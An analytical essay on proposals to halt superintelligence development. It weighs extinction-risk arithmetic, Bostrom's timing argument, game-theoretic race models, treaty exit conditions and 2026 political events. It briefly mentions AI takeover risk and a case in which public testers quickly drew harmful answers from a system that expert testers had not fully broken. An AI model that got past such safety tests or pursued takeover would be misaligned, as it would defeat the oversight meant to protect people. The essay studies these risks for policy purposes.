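The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2 per cent. With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström, who discusses Aaronson's proposal, warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of disaster would pass one half by the 35th release (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.507).

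Aaronson's 2 per cent covers AI development as a whole. Divided equally among 35 releases, it would allow each a risk of about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700. No current test could show that a model is that safe. But the risks may not be independent. If the risk depends entirely on whether current training methods produce hostile goals in very capable systems, most releases might be harmless and one might carry nearly all the danger. The total could then stay near 2 per cent, but a long run of safe releases would give little reassurance about the next one.

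### What a halt would cost

About 60 million people die each year, and some supporters of AI expect superintelligence to cure most of the diseases that kill them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building superintelligence would then increase their expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97 per cent.

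That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most campaigners want a delay. Bostrom also models delays, and under many assumptions he recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

On a rough calculation, if superintelligence would prevent all deaths, each year of delay would mean the deaths of 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. Removing a 10 per cent risk of extinction would therefore justify a halt of up to about 13 years, which is less than the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the limit rises to about 130 years. It rises much further if future generations count, since extinction would prevent them from living. The case for hurrying therefore depends on both spectacular medical progress and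 a focus on people alive today. It is also weaker if existing AI can deliver much of that progress during a halt.

Aaronson accepts a 2 per cent risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, about half of it from AI. On those figures, AI would have to remove roughly two thirds of the remaining 3 per cent to offset a 2 per cent risk from AI itself. The median superforecaster put the total at only 1 per cent, which would leave too little other risk for AI to remove. Aaronson's argument therefore works best for people who think extinction is fairly likely from other causes but unlikely from AI.

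Enforcing a ban would also give governments more power, because inspectors would have to monitor data centres and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it gives people who think superintelligence is far off or impossible no reason to accept the new surveillance powers.

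A halt might increase the danger it is meant to prevent. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. This could happen if companies kept collecting chips during the halt and then made a sudden leap when it ended. Governments could reduce this risk by tracking chips and raising the limits gradually.

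Rivals who do not stop are a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A national halt therefore gains little time unless other countries join it.

### When rival states would prefer to pause

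Critics often assume that each country does better by racing, whatever the others do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and an uncontrolled superintelligence means a loss of C for both states. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

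A state prefers to keep to a mutual pause when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

where r is the risk from racing (0.15), q is the state's chance of losing if both pause, and σ measures uncertainty about who could build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, the model gives these thresholds.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
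|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first case, both states race if C, the harm from catastrophe divided by the value of victory, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, both would prefer a mutual pause, but each has to trust the other to keep to it. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it will keep to a pause when C is above 0.4, but the other state will do so only when C is above 2.8.

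Some of the assumptions favour pausing. In this model, a pausing state can still win the race, so pausing is a slower and perfectly safe way to build superintelligence, and waiting has no downside of its own. The states also move only once and agree on the danger. If both thought racing carried a 1 per cent risk, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 3.8, so disagreement about the risk would also make a pause harder to agree on. Anthony Aguirre, one of the model's creators, heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition.

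*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states already in a race for advanced AI, where the state that comes second gets almost nothing. Catastrophe would hurt both states equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to go first. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not slow the race. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of winning.

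The models differ mainly on whether one state's restraint makes everyone safer. It does in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a careful winner avoids the catastrophe. In Tan's model, a state that holds back mostly leaves its rival to run the same risk. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains. Sharing should also help in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a smaller advantage for the winner lowers the thresholds.

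### Who could end a halt

A halt also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. The main proposals for AI differ widely on this point. They include a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

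| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly after years of success in alignment research, expert consensus and controls on misuse |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for a time the most advanced AI | Never for superintelligence; for other AI, once federal safety rules exist |
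| Finke | Training runs above a computing limit | After five years, if the parties accept conditions that a new organization proposes |

"Broad scientific consensus" is a demanding condition when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. If it means unanimity, even a safe system might never pass. Suppose each of 20 experts has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system. All 20 would approve it only about 12 per cent of the time, but at least 15 would approve it about 99 per cent of the time. If each expert had an independent 30 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, at least 15 of them would almost never approve it. Requiring a large majority would therefore work much better than requiring unanimity, provided the experts do not all rely on the same flawed test.

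Tests can be flawed. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke considers asking an expert council to estimate the overall risk, but governments may reject its answer if they weigh unemployment or military danger differently. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems chosen in advance, which would be easier to verify. But companies would then have an incentive to meet the wording of the conditions without making AI safe. Finke recommends spending the first five years of the agreement working out the conditions. If the parties still disagreed, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw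 with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up.

A fixed term prevents a few dissenters from prolonging the halt forever, but it could also end the halt while AI is still dangerous. Companies might spend the five years preparing to race as soon as the halt expired.

A halt is also more useful if researchers learn something during it. Scher and colleagues want to use the time for alignment research, but they think the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems too advanced to study safely. If so, success with weaker systems may never convince the most worried people. That is a reason to decide, before a halt begins, what evidence from weaker systems would count.

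### The political debate in 2026

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a ban as one way humanity might survive AI. They think a ban is hard to achieve because every country wants the benefits of AI, and they suggest using accidents to build support. The events of 2026 partly support their view. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for a slower pace. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman did not mean stopping, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

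Vredenburgh gives two reasons not to rely on accidents. Some risks build up gradually, as in a banking system that seems sound until it suddenly fails, so there may be no early accident to learn from. It would also be wrong for a regulator to leave safety rules weak in the hope that other people's injuries would build support for a ban.

Governments have mostly discussed oversight. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that leaders wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). A halt of the kind MIRI's researchers propose cannot begin without the United States.

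Sanders and Casar's bill goes much further, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) commits its signatories to a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all", which is a different aim from stopping it.

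Anthropic's pause on 30 November came closer to a halt, but it covers only the general release of new advanced models. Scher and colleagues want developers to stop before they train a dangerous system, because once it exists, governments have to control every use of it, including inside the company that built it.
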